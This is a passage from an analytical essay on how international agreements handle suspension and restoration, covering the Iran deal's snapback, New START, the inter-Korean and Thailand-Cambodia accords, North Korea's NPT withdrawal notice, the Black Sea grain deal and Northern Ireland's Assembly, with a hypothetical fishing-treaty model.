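Iran kept to the deal for more than two years after the relief began, and for a year after the United States left. The threat of a snapback could have deterred defection, but other explanations fit just as well. Iran was selling oil again and expected foreign investment, inspectors were likely to detect large violations, and the United States could restore its own sanctions without asking the Council. The record offers no way to separate the effect of the UN threat from the effects of these other factors.

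The period after 2018 is more informative. The Europeans could have triggered the snapback at any time, yet Iran went from modest breaches to enriching uranium to 60%. One likely reason is that American sanctions were already doing most of the economic damage. Davenport expected the return of the UN sanctions to have little economic effect because the American ones had ended nearly all the business that the deal allowed. By late 2025, Iran had also been bombed. The UN penalty still had legal and political effects, including a binding order to stop enrichment, but Iran had far less to lose from it than in 2016.

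Iran might have gone further without the threat of snapback. It did not leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in those years, and it threatened to do so only if the sanctions returned. But Iran's threat also gave the Europeans a reason not to trigger snapback. Each side could hold back for fear of the other's response while Iran's nuclear programme advanced.

The threat did win some concessions from Iran as the Europeans prepared to use it. Two days before the European notice, Iran announced that inspectors were back in the country and had access to its working nuclear power plant at Bushehr. On 9 September, during the 30-day countdown, it signed an agreement with the IAEA on resuming inspections, possibly because of the notice. The agreement set no deadlines for Iran, and the Europeans, who could not check Iran's compliance before the 30 days ran out, were unwilling to accept it.

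### When the other side breaks the deal

Iran had the same right as the other parties to refer a complaint to the Joint Commission. But if Iran had taken the American breach all the way to the Security Council, the Council would have voted on whether to continue the sanctions relief, and an American veto would have restored the sanctions on Iran, even though Iran was the victim of the breach.

Iran's only real response was to stop meeting its own commitments. The deal records Iran's warning that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to do so "in whole or in part". Iran did roughly this from 2019, in stages that it said it would reverse if the economic benefits returned. It used one participant's breach to justify reducing its obligations to all of them. The Europeans called this defection, while China said American pressure had left Iran no choice.

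The deal also gave the Europeans little help in responding to the American defection. They wanted Iran to stay within the limits, but American sanctions deterred their companies from trading with it. They could not make the United States comply, and using the snapback would punish Iran for leaving a deal that no longer benefited it. A dispute procedure that can penalize only one party gives that party little protection if its partners defect first.

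### All or nothing

The snapback restores all the old UN sanctions at once, whether Iran slightly exceeds its stockpile limit or stops inspections altogether, whereas a trade suspension has to match the harm. The Council may adopt a smaller package instead, but that would need nine votes and no veto, and the snapback was designed to avoid the risk of a veto. Participants could make a partial response outside the Council, for instance by restoring some of their own sanctions.

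A government that wants to preserve the deal will ignore small breaches if the only UN penalty would probably destroy it. None of Iran's five steps in 2019 and 2020 was clearly worth ending the deal over, and each made the next look less dramatic. The Europeans started the dispute procedure after the fifth step and then froze it. Graded penalties might have let them restore, say, one set of restrictions when Iran began to enrich at Fordow and lift it when Iran stopped.

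Iran's engineers also learned to build and run advanced centrifuges during the years when the Europeans held back. The restored resolutions forbid Iran to use that knowledge but do not remove it.

### What an end date does to a threat

The expiry date gave Iran a reason to wait. If it could hold the Europeans off until 18 October 2025, the sanctions would end for good and any future ones would face a Russian or Chinese veto. The Europeans had to use the snapback before then or lose it. Because the countdown took 30 days, they had to send their notice by about 17 September. The full 65-day process would have required them to start by mid-August, which helps explain why they relied on a referral more than five years old.

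The fishing treaty shows how a deadline can change a decision when nothing else has changed. Suppose Norra has overfished and Sund may bring back some old duties once, which is worth 2 to Sund. If Sund holds off for a season with the threat still in place, there is a 20% chance that Norra agrees to a settlement worth 6. If Norra does not agree, Sund can bring back the duties the following season, when they are worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from today's standpoint. Waiting is then worth

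0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 2.64

Sund therefore waits until the last season before its right expires. In that season, failed talks would leave it with nothing, so waiting is worth only 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, and Sund brings back the duties even though Norra has behaved no worse than before.

An extension can make waiting worthwhile again, but in this example only if the chance of a settlement is above about 5%. The Europeans offered Iran an extension if it restored the inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Each condition would have made a settlement more likely. Iran did not take up the offer before the notice. Russia's first draft for an extension had no such conditions, and would have stopped the Council from considering the deal while the extension lasted. Western members objected that this would also have blocked the snapback. Russia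 and China dropped that clause, but still asked nothing of Iran in return.

Davenport (2025) doubted in *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* that a short extension would be enough, even if everyone agreed to one. After the June strikes, Iran insisted on its right to enrich uranium, while the United States demanded that Iran give up enrichment. Six more months would have preserved the threat of snapback without bringing the two positions closer.

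Under the deal, the EU and the United States were to take a further step in lifting sanctions after eight years, or earlier if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Negotiators could have made the snapback end only when the IAEA reached that conclusion, so that Iran would have gained nothing by waiting. But Iran might well have refused, because it would have had no guarantee of ever becoming an ordinary member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was one of the main things it wanted from the deal.

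### Getting the sanctions lifted again

The government that had sent the notice could stop the 30-day countdown by telling the Council that Iran had resolved the problem, and the sanctions relief would then continue. Resolution 2231 has no rule for lifting the sanctions a second time once the 30 days have passed, and no provision for reviving the deal.

The snapback revived the original dispute over enrichment along with the sanctions. One of the restored resolutions, Resolution 1929 of 2010, commits the Council to suspend its measures while Iran suspends all enrichment, as verified by the IAEA. Iran had rejected that demand for years, and the 2015 deal succeeded partly because it allowed limited enrichment.

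Any other route to lifting the sanctions needs a new resolution, which the United States, the United Kingdom or France can veto. The reversed vote applies only to restoring sanctions, so one permanent member can bring them back and one can then keep them in place indefinitely. Russia and China pose a further difficulty, because voting to lift the sanctions would imply that the sanctions exist, though diplomats could probably find wording to avoid this.

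This became a practical problem in 2026. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and a ceasefire followed in April. On 14 June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that opened 60 days of negotiations. Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) reported at the time that economic relief for Iran would have to go through the divided Council. The talks produced no settlement, and in September the IAEA's board again referred Iran to the Council for non-compliance.

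By mid-November 2026 the fighting had paused but the conflict was unresolved. UNN's *Iran has set seven conditions for resuming negotiations with the United States* reported that Iran was demanding an end to American sanctions and the naval blockade, among other conditions, before it would negotiate. Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026) reported that Iran's foreign ministry denied on 15 November that it was discussing the nuclear programme. Inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium stockpile since June 2025.

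### Was it a good design?

The strongest argument for the snapback is that it may have made the 2015 deal possible, whatever it did for compliance afterwards. Western governments had spent years building the UN sanctions and would have been reluctant to give them up if Russia or China could veto their return. The reversed vote let them offer Iran relief at the start, instead of holding it back until they trusted Iran. The rule also worked as written when the Europeans used it in 2025, with the support of a majority of the Council.

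Critics can reply that an automatic penalty settles only the vote, and that governments still have to stop the arms shipments and freeze the money. Davenport warned before the sanctions returned that many might see them as unjust after the Israeli and American strikes. Russia and China did not accept the result, even though they had agreed to the rule in a unanimous vote ten years earlier. A slower procedure with a neutral finding might have left them with fewer objections, but it seems unlikely that either would have enforced sanctions it opposed for other reasons.

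The reversed vote worked better than the rest of the design. Tying it to an all-or-nothing penalty with a fixed end date did more damage, in a deal that gave Iran no useful remedy when the United States withdrew.

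## Suspension without an agreed procedure

The Iran deal specified almost every step between a complaint and the return of sanctions, but many agreements specify no procedure for suspension. A government that wants to stop meeting its obligations then has to devise its own, and its partner has to decide whether to accept it. India devised its own procedure for the Indus Waters Treaty, Russia for a nuclear arms treaty and a grain export deal, South Korea for a military agreement, and Thailand for a peace declaration. More unusually, North Korea paused its own withdrawal from a treaty one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect.

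These five cases show how governments behave when an agreement has no procedure for suspension. All five are known because something went wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such agreements fail.

### New START: the limits outlast the inspections

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries inspected each other's bases and notified each other when they moved or converted a weapon. By early 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,311 notifications, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Putin's arms treaty suspension further strains US-Russia relations* (2023). A joint commission heard complaints but could make decisions only if both governments agreed. Either country could withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary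 events threatened its supreme interests, but the treaty had no suspension clause.

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2022 Russia refused to restart them and postponed a meeting of the treaty's commission, and in January 2023 the US State Department reported that Russia was not complying. On 21 February President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, he said Russia would resume only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought France and the United Kingdom into arms control talks.

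Russia gave several reasons. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2023) lists an old complaint that the United States had not permanently disabled some of its bombers and submarine launchers, and a new one that American inspectors would pass what they learned to Ukraine for use in attacks. Russia also alleged a "material violation" of the treaty, and the Russian Foreign Ministry (2023) argued that the country's security situation had changed radically. These arguments resemble the two main grounds in the Vienna Convention, material breach and fundamental change of circumstances. The treaty regulated bombers and launchers but not American help for Ukraine. Russia also skipped the three months' notice that the Convention normally requires.

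The United States called Russia's suspension of New START "legally invalid" and insisted that Russia was still bound by the treaty, according to *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty*, which the State Department published in 2023. Its countermeasures closely matched the breach. From 1 June it stopped telling Russia the status and location of its missiles and launchers, because Russia had stopped sharing the same information, and it also began revoking visas (Meduza, *U.S. announces countermeasures in response to Russia’s violation of New START*, 2023). It told Russia about the steps in advance and described them as reversible (The Washington Times, 2023).

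This was a careful use of the law of countermeasures, but it put little pressure on Russia. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2024) points out that Putin's announcement mostly confirmed what Russia was already doing. Russia had given up inspecting US bases, so it did not lose much when the United States barred its inspectors.

The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* explains that Russia promised to keep respecting the warhead limits and sending some notifications. Both governments said until the end that they were keeping to the limits, but without inspections neither could be sure of the other. American officials later judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. Inspections are meant to detect such small excesses, and satellites are poor at counting the warheads inside a missile.

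The inspections never resumed. In June 2023 the United States offered talks without preconditions on nuclear risks and on what should follow the treaty. The Deep Cuts Commission (2023), a group of American, Russian and German arms control specialists, saw no sign by late November that Russia was ready to begin. Putin had tied the restart to the war in Ukraine, and the United States would not change its policy on the war to restore inspections of Russian bases.

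New START was bound to expire on 5 February 2026 because the United States and Russia had already used its only extension. In 2025, Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that President Trump did not commit himself and wanted a new treaty that included China, which refused. Trump also called New START a "bad deal" that was being "grossly violated", according to *No limits, no inspections* (Fox News, 2026). The day after the treaty expired, Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, dismissed a report that the two sides might informally observe the limits for six more months. He said any extension would have to be formal, according to *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

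Both governments agreed at the time that they needed to start talks quickly. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that talks had still not begun six months later. In late September Peskov complained that they should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it and did not mention treaty negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

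The suspension did not make New START end any sooner, but it used up three years in which the two governments might have negotiated a replacement. It also gave Trump a good argument against keeping the old limits. But he wanted China in any new treaty too, a demand that even a fully working New START would not have met.

### The two Koreas: a partial suspension that spread

In September 2018 the defence ministers of North and South Korea signed an agreement to prevent clashes along their border. It banned artillery drills and large field exercises within five kilometres of the border, set up buffer zones at sea, and barred military aircraft from the airspace on both sides of the border. Each side also removed 11 guard posts. The agreement provided for a joint military committee, which never met, and had no provision for suspension.

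South Korea did have a procedure in its own law, which allows the president to suspend agreements with the North for a set period when national security requires it. On 21 November 2023 North Korea launched a spy satellite, defying UN resolutions. The next day South Korea suspended the no-fly zone "until mutual trust is restored" and resumed surveillance flights near the border.

The South presented this as a limited step and left the rules for land and sea in place. But the satellite launch did not breach the 2018 agreement, and South Korean officers had long complained that the no-fly zone kept their drones away from the border, so suspension gave the South something it wanted. The South also had older grievances, having counted about 3,600 North Korean violations in five years. Most were minor, such as leaving coastal guns uncovered, but in December 2022 the North had flown drones into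 South Korean airspace.

North Korea responded to South Korea's partial suspension on 23 November by declaring that the agreement no longer bound it, and it soon began rebuilding its guard posts. In January 2024 it fired about 200 shells into the sea near the South's border islands, and South Korean marines held a live-fire drill in response. By then South Korea was observing rules that the North had abandoned. It suspended the rest of the agreement on 4 June 2024, after the North had sent hundreds of balloons carrying rubbish across the border. The North sent the balloons in response to leaflets that South Korean activists had been sending the other way.

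The South made its return conditional on restored trust but didn't define what would count as restored trust. The North had no reason to try to meet the condition, since its leader, Kim Jong Un, had renounced unification at the end of 2023 and declared the South a hostile state. A new South Korean president, Lee Jae-myung, took office in June 2025 and switched off the loudspeakers that broadcast propaganda across the border. In August he promised to restore the agreement step by step. Kim's sister dismissed Lee's overtures, and by the end of 2025 the North had accepted none of his proposals. A government that suspends an agreement unilaterally can resume its own part, but it needs the other side's cooperation to restore the agreement.

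### Thailand and Cambodia: sixteen days

Thailand and Cambodia fought for five days in July 2025 over their disputed border. On 26 October their prime ministers signed a declaration in Kuala Lumpur, with Trump and Malaysia's prime minister as witnesses. Under the text, published by the White House as *Joint Declaration* (2025), both armies were to pull heavy weapons back from the border while observers from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, watched. Existing border committees were to handle disputes, and Thailand was to release the 18 Cambodian soldiers it held. The declaration did not provide for finding a breach, imposing a penalty or restarting the agreement after a suspension.

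On 10 November a landmine injured Thai soldiers on patrol. Thai officials examined the site, found three more mines around the crater and concluded that Cambodian forces had laid them recently. The next day, 16 days after the signing, Thailand paused the main parts of the declaration and kept the 18 Cambodian soldiers in detention. It continued work it could do alone, such as clearing mines and shutting down online scams, according to the *Summary of Press Briefing on the Thailand - Cambodia Border Situation* (2025) from Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Cambodia denied laying new mines, as Niem (2025) reports in *Cambodia rejects Thai claims of new landmines amid Peace Accord suspension*.

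The ASEAN observers were supposed to verify what happened on the border, but Thailand investigated the incident, reached its finding and imposed the penalty before they had seen the site. The ministry promised to invite them "at the first available opportunity". Thailand may have been right about the mines, but because no neutral person had looked at the evidence first, Cambodia could easily treat the finding as propaganda.

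Thailand also expanded its terms for resuming within a day. On 11 November it asked Cambodia to express regret to the injured soldiers' families, investigate and prevent another incident. The next day it wanted an apology and punishment for those involved, according to the ministry's *Summary of Press Briefing on the briefing to the diplomatic corps* (2025). It also required all hostilities to have "truly ceased", and even then promised only to reconsider whether resuming was feasible and appropriate. Cambodia could therefore have met all the terms of 11 November and still not known whether it would get its soldiers back.

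On 12 November gunfire at another point on the border killed a Cambodian civilian, and each side blamed the other. *Cambodia’s repeated violations of the Joint Declaration* (2025), from Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, counted a second Cambodian violation that day. Heavy fighting resumed in early December and lasted almost three weeks. The two rounds of fighting in 2025 killed at least 150 people and displaced about a million.

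The defence ministers agreed on a new ceasefire from noon on 27 December, this time with a test for the restart. Thailand would return the 18 soldiers once the ceasefire had held fully for 72 hours, according to *Cambodia, Thailand Agree on Immediate Ceasefire Effective from Noon* (2025) by AKP, Cambodia's state news agency. Thailand accused Cambodia of flying drones during those hours, which could have started another argument about sincerity, but it released the soldiers on 31 December, about a day late. AKP's *Cambodia, Thailand Outlines Mechanisms for Effective Ceasefire Implementation* (2025) describes a further agreement to use liaison units on the border to deal with incidents quickly. The two sides also reaffirmed their earlier agreements, which formally restored the October declaration, but they still wrote no rule for what follows a breach.

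The truce was holding in late November 2026, though each government had accused the other of violations. ASEAN's secretary-general called it fragile and said of the committees meant to settle the dispute that "not much is happening" (The Straits Times, *ASEAN sec-gen warns of renewed Thai-Cambodian clashes*, 2026). *Asean monitors* (Beltran, 2026) quotes analysts who worry that observers who cannot enforce the truce merely support each side's propaganda. Both armies agreed to stay where they were on 27 December, so each keeps any ground it gained in the fighting until the committees settle the dispute.

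The two countries are making more progress at sea than on land. Thailand ended a 2001 agreement on sharing offshore oil and gas, and in June 2026 Cambodia began a UN-backed conciliation process before a five-member commission. Thailand took part, and on 27 November the two agreed to let the commission visit the disputed islands, according to The Straits Times' *Cambodia, Thailand agree to maritime site visit in dispute proceedings*. Cambodia had a procedure it could start in the maritime dispute, but the absence of fighting over the seabed also helps.

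### North Korea's notice: one day left on the clock

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw if extraordinary events jeopardize its supreme interests. The member must explain those events and give three months' notice, which gives the other members time to negotiate or prepare. North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993, after inspectors asked to visit two sites where they suspected it was hiding nuclear waste. On 11 June, the day before the notice ran out, it agreed with the United States to suspend its withdrawal for "as long as it considers necessary".

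The treaty had no provision for suspending a notice of withdrawal. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, but does not mention suspending one. For nearly ten years North Korea behaved as though it had a special status between membership and withdrawal, and allowed only some of the inspections that other members had to accept. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. That deal collapsed in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.

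On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect at once. It counted all but one day of the notice period as served in 1993, so it considered itself out of the treaty on 11 January. If the 1993 statement had revoked the notice, North Korea needed to give a new one and remained a member until at least April. The members have never settled which date is right or whether the withdrawal was valid. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a paper on how such agreements might end, cites the case as a warning about withdrawal clauses and notes that the United Nations does not recognize the withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

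Suppose a fishing treaty lets Norra or Sund leave on 90 days' notice, and Sund needs 60 days to prepare its fleet for a season without limits. Norra gives notice, then pauses the notice period on day 89 in return for lower duties. If the count later resumes where it stopped, Norra can leave with one day's warning. Sund must either keep its fleet ready for years or accept that it will be unprepared if Norra leaves, and Norra can demand a new concession whenever it likes.

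A treaty can prevent this by requiring a government that halts its withdrawal notice to restart the notice period from the beginning if it later decides to leave. The drawback is that governments would then be less willing to halt. North Korea might have refused to suspend its notice in June 1993 if doing so had meant giving up the three months it had already served. Three more months in 2003 probably would not have changed much either, because the Security Council was divided over what to do and its members could see the crisis coming well before January.

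### The Black Sea grain deal: four days out, then gone

In July 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion, Russia and Ukraine agreed to let ships carry Ukrainian grain through the Black Sea. They would not sign an agreement with each other, so each signed one with Turkey and the United Nations. Inspectors from all four checked the ships near Istanbul, mainly for weapons. The deal ran for 120 days and renewed automatically unless a party gave notice to end or change it. In a separate memorandum, the UN promised to help Russia export its own food and fertilizer. Neither the deal nor the memorandum provided for suspension.

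On 29 October drones attacked Russian warships at Sevastopol. Russia blamed Ukraine, claimed that the attackers had used the grain corridor, and suspended its participation indefinitely. The UN replied that no grain ships had been in the corridor that night.

After Russia suspended its participation, Ukraine, Turkey and the UN agreed on a schedule of sailings without it, and 12 ships carrying more than 350,000 tonnes of food left Ukrainian ports on 31 October. Russia could now either attack merchant ships sailing under a UN and Turkish plan or let them leave without its inspectors on board. It returned on 2 November, citing a written guarantee from Ukraine, passed on by Turkey and the UN, that the corridor would not be used for military purposes. Ukraine said it had promised nothing beyond what it had already signed.

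The deal lasted another eight months. Russia agreed to renew it for 120 days in November, then for 60 days in March 2023 and another 60 in May. Russia complained that the UN had not delivered on the memorandum, and it wanted its state agricultural bank back in SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment instructions. The UN proposed a workaround through a subsidiary of the bank, but Russia did not take it up and ended the deal on 17 July. By then ships had carried almost 33 million tonnes of food. Russia bombed Ukrainian ports in the following weeks. Ukraine opened its own route along the western coast, and by the end of the year that route had carried large amounts of grain.

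### Did the missing procedure matter?

| Agreement | Who suspended it, and the condition for return | What continued | Did it come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START | Russia; an end to US support for Ukraine, and wider arms talks | Warhead limits, without inspections | No; it expired in 2026 |
| Inter-Korean agreement | South Korea; restored trust | Land and sea rules, on the South's side, for six months | Not by the end of 2025 |
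| Thailand–Cambodia declaration | Thailand; accountability and an end to hostilities | Mine clearance and action on scams | Yes, after three weeks of fighting |
| Grain deal | Russia; a guarantee against military use | The shipments | Yes, after four days; it ended in 2023 |

North Korea's case doesn't fit in the table, because what it suspended was its own exit.

Thailand's case is the best evidence that a missing procedure can speed up a collapse. If the declaration had required observers to report before either side suspended anything, the observers could have reached the minefield in a few days. If it had also named a modest first response, such as delaying the release of the prisoners, Thailand's government could have shown its voters that it was doing something while the weapons kept moving back from the border. But a rule about mines would not have resolved the two countries' claims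 to the same land. The Korean case suggests something similar on a smaller scale. With an agreed escalation ladder, the North might have understood that losing the no-fly zone was the first step and not the end of the agreement, though it may not have cared.

New START, by contrast, suggests that the lack of an agreed suspension procedure can help. A strict rule on material breach might have forced the United States to choose in 2023 between ignoring the lack of inspections and giving up the whole treaty. Because the treaty had no rule on suspension, Russia could stop inspections while keeping to the limits, and the United States could call this illegal while doing much the same. Both avoided an open arms race for three years, although it is impossible to know whether either would otherwise have started one.

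The lack of an agreed procedure also helped in the grain dispute. No panel had to decide whether the drones had used the corridor, so Russia could return and Ukraine could give a guarantee without either admitting fault. A formal finding that Ukraine had breached the agreement, or that Russia was mistaken, would have made that harder. North Korea used the same kind of gap to maintain a threat for a decade.

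The two agreements that resumed had conditions anyone could check: a signed guarantee and 72 hours without fighting. Conditions such as "trust" and "accountability" left the decision entirely to the government that had suspended. Clear conditions may not be the reason the two agreements resumed, because governments that want to return have every reason to set conditions that are easy to meet. In October 2022, Russia could have demanded an end to Western arms deliveries, as it did over New START four months later, but it asked for a signed guarantee instead.

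### What the mediators could and could not do

Turkey and the UN brought Russia back in four days, much faster than any other mediator discussed here. They already ran the inspection centre in Istanbul, so they could talk to both sides without setting up a new channel and keep the ships moving in the meantime. Turkey also mattered to Russia as a large trading partner that had not joined the Western sanctions.

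The same mediators, working under the same text, failed in July 2023. Russia's interests had changed by then. In October 2022 it still hoped the memorandum would open up its own exports, and leaving would have lost it that chance without stopping Ukraine's grain shipments. By the following summer it had sold a record harvest without most of the help it had asked for, and it had largely given up on getting the rest. In the fishing model's terms, V, the value of staying in, had fallen close to W, the value of being out.

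Continuing the shipments without Russia also helped only while Russia was unwilling to attack them. Its restraint in October 2022 reduced what it could gain by suspending its participation, but no clause in the deal guaranteed that restraint. When Russia left for good on 17 July 2023, it withdrew its guarantees of safe passage, and the corridor closed. Two days later it announced that it would treat ships bound for Ukrainian ports as possible carriers of military cargo.

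## Restoring what was suspended: Northern Ireland, Kyoto and CITES

In November 2022 a written guarantee was enough to bring Russia back into the grain deal. Most suspensions are harder to end, because the two sides disagree about what needs fixing and who can confirm that it has been fixed. Negotiators can settle those points before anyone breaks the agreement, as they did for the Kyoto climate treaty, but in Northern Ireland the British government had to work them out after it had suspended the Assembly.

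### What a restart rule has to settle

A complete restart rule answers five questions. The fishing treaty could answer each of them in more than one way:

- What must the offender do? Norra might have to keep to the limit for a season, pay for the extra 3,000 tonnes or replace its scales.
- Who certifies that it has done so? Norra would certify itself too early, and Sund might refuse for as long as it profits from the suspension, so the job probably belongs to the panel.
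- Does the return follow automatically from the certificate, or does someone have to vote for it? Anyone with a vote can ask for something extra in exchange.
- Does everything come back at once? Sund could reopen its ports when Norra replaces the scales, and keep its duties until the season ends.
- What happens to gains made in the meantime? Norra may have bought boats with the profits of overfishing, and Sund may have promised Norra's place in its harbours to someone else.

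The answer to the first question also determines how much a treaty can demand of a suspended member that wants to return. If the panel never makes a mistake, steady compliance is worth 30 to Norra and permanent suspension is worth 10, so Norra would give up as much as 20 to return. If a bigger fleet earns Norra 2 a season when it fishes without limits, staying out is worth 20, and Norra would give up no more than 10. If the treaty demands more than that, Norra will stay out and the suspension will become permanent, even if the drafters meant it to be temporary.

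### Northern Ireland: a power the agreement did not contain

The Belfast Agreement of April 1998, also called the Good Friday Agreement, ended most of the violence between unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. It combined a deal among the region's parties with a treaty between the British and Irish governments. The two communities would share power in an elected Assembly and an Executive led by a First Minister and a deputy First Minister. Neither minister could stay in office without the other.

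The parties also promised to use any influence they had to get paramilitary groups to give up their weapons within two years, a process known as decommissioning. The agreement set no penalty for failure. The Assembly could exclude a party from office, but only with votes from both communities, and nationalists were unlikely to vote against Sinn Féin, the party linked to the Irish Republican Army (IRA). The agreement provided for reviews when difficulties arose, but not for suspending the Assembly.

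The Ulster Unionists, then the largest unionist party, joined the Executive in December 1999, expecting the IRA to start decommissioning within two months. It didn't, and the Ulster Unionist leader, David Trimble, prepared to resign as First Minister. The British Parliament quickly passed a law that let the government suspend the Assembly, and the government suspended it from 12 February 2000. Sinn Féin objected that Britain had given itself a power the agreement did not contain, and the IRA broke off its contacts with the international commission on decommissioning.

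The UK Parliament's *Northern Ireland Act 2000* specified what had to stop during a suspension. The Assembly could not meet or legislate, ministers lost their posts, and the council that brought together ministers from both parts of Ireland ceased to operate. The Act set no test for restoring the Assembly. The Northern Ireland Secretary, a British minister, had to start a review and take account of its result, but could then restore the Assembly on any date. A bill published by the Quill Project, an archive of negotiating records, would have tied suspension and restoration to a July 1999 joint statement by the British and Irish governments, but it never became law.

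The Act dealt more carefully with what happened during a suspension. Ministers who were still eligible got their posts back when devolution was restored, so Trimble did not have to win another vote he might have lost. An amendment in May 2000 also stopped a restored Assembly from simply annulling the rules British ministers had made in its absence.

The first suspension ended on 30 May 2000, after the IRA promised to put its weapons beyond use and let two foreign statesmen inspect some of its arms dumps. A year later it had still not given up any weapons, and Trimble resigned on 1 July 2001. The Assembly then had six weeks to fill the two top posts. If it failed, the Northern Ireland Secretary, John Reid, would have to call an election, which was likely to strengthen the parties least willing to compromise.

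The Act gave Reid a way around the deadline. If a post was vacant when a suspension began, the law treated it as having fallen vacant on the day the Assembly returned, so the six weeks started again. Reid suspended the Assembly from 11 August, under the Northern Ireland Office's *Northern Ireland Act 2000 (Suspension of Devolved Government) Order 2001* (2001), and restored it a day later. A letter from the Northern Ireland Office to a party leader gave the new deadline as midnight on 22 September. Reid then suspended the Assembly for another day and gained six more weeks.

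The IRA put its first weapons beyond use in October, and the Assembly re-elected Trimble on 6 November, two days after the latest deadline. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, upheld his election by three votes to two.

The last suspension was much longer. In October 2002 police raided Sinn Féin's offices at the Assembly, looking for evidence of an IRA spy ring. Unionists threatened to leave the Executive, and Reid suspended the Assembly from 15 October. British ministers ran Northern Ireland for the next four and a half years. Their power to legislate for it by order lasted only six months at a time, and they extended it nine times.

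In December 2005 prosecutors dropped the charges over the alleged spy ring, and one of the three accused admitted that he had been a British informer. The police still maintained that the IRA had been spying. The end of the case did not restore the Assembly, because the Act did not link restoration to the event that had triggered the suspension.

### Certifying that the IRA had changed

By 2003 unionists' concerns went beyond one raid, and they wanted to know whether the IRA had given up violence and crime for good. The international commission on decommissioning could confirm only what had happened to the weapons, so the British and Irish governments set up the Independent Monitoring Commission, which began work in January 2004.

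Britain appointed two of the Independent Monitoring Commission's four members and Ireland one, and the fourth was an American, according to the Commission's final report (Independent Monitoring Commission, 2011). None of the accused groups had a seat, although most ceasefire commissions include the parties. The members had access to secret intelligence and published the criteria they would use. They reported on paramilitary groups every six months, and neither the governments nor the Commission could delay a report, so they could not time findings for political convenience.

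The Commission could also recommend penalties. In April 2004 it advised the British government to act against the public funding of Sinn Féin and of a small unionist party linked to a loyalist paramilitary group, and said it would have recommended excluding both from office if the Assembly had been sitting. In February 2005 it held the IRA responsible for a large bank robbery in Belfast. The IRA ended its armed campaign that July and decommissioned its weapons in September. In February 2006 the Commission concluded that the financial penalties were no longer necessary but said it would recommend them again if the facts changed. A small penalty with its own restart rule thus operated alongside the main suspension, which remained all or nothing.

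A body of this kind can also apply a more sensible test than politicians would write into a law. According to 4NI's *IMC reports broadly 'favourable' changes* (2006), the Commission found that the IRA was no longer engaged in terrorism but still had a command structure. A simple rule would have counted that structure against the IRA, but the Commission thought the structure was keeping members on a peaceful path.

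It also checked the British side. Britain had just over 14,100 troops at 24 bases in Northern Ireland in 2004, and by July 2007 it had 4,275 at 13 bases, below the maximum it had agreed to. Republicans could therefore see an outside body holding the government to its promises too.

The Commission's contribution to the restoration is difficult to assess. Its members hesitated to claim credit, though they report that many observers thought the Assembly could not have returned without them. The British government's *Written ministerial statement final report of the Independent Monitoring Commission* credited it with a "significant part". Sinn Féin opposed the Commission throughout. In *Monitoring Commission will not be missed as final report heralds closure* (2011), published in the party's newspaper, Phoblacht, a Sinn Féin Assembly member says the body existed only to give unionists political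 cover. The article also notes that the Commission had no basis in the 1998 agreement.

The loyalist groups received the same scrutiny in the same reports as the IRA, but they changed much more slowly and mostly kept their weapons until 2009 or 2010. The Commission attributes the difference to the IRA's firmer leadership. Sinn Féin also stood to gain several seats in a restored Executive, while the loyalists' political allies stood to gain almost nothing. Certification probably helped most where a party already wanted what restoration would give it.

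### The end of the power to suspend

The British and Irish governments brought the parties together at St Andrews in Scotland in October 2006. Under the resulting agreement, Sinn Féin would support the police and the courts, and the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), which had overtaken Trimble's party, would share power with Sinn Féin. This time the parties faced a deadline, and the Assembly would dissolve if they had not formed an Executive by 26 March 2007.

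Sinn Féin accepted the police in January 2007. *The Northern Ireland Act 2000 (Restoration of Devolved Government) Order 2007* (2007) set the return of devolved government for 26 March, under a legal duty that the new agreement had created. The DUP wanted a few more weeks, and once it had publicly committed to a date, Parliament moved the return to 8 May. The Executive took office that day, and Parliament repealed the 2000 Act, so British ministers could no longer suspend the Assembly by order.

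The parties could still bring down the Executive themselves. Sinn Féin's deputy First Minister, Martin McGuinness, resigned in January 2017 over a badly run heating subsidy, and Northern Ireland had no Executive for three years. The DUP's First Minister, Paul Givan, resigned in February 2022 over trade checks after Brexit, which left Northern Ireland without an Executive for another two years. Together these gaps lasted slightly longer than all the suspensions between 2000 and 2007 combined.

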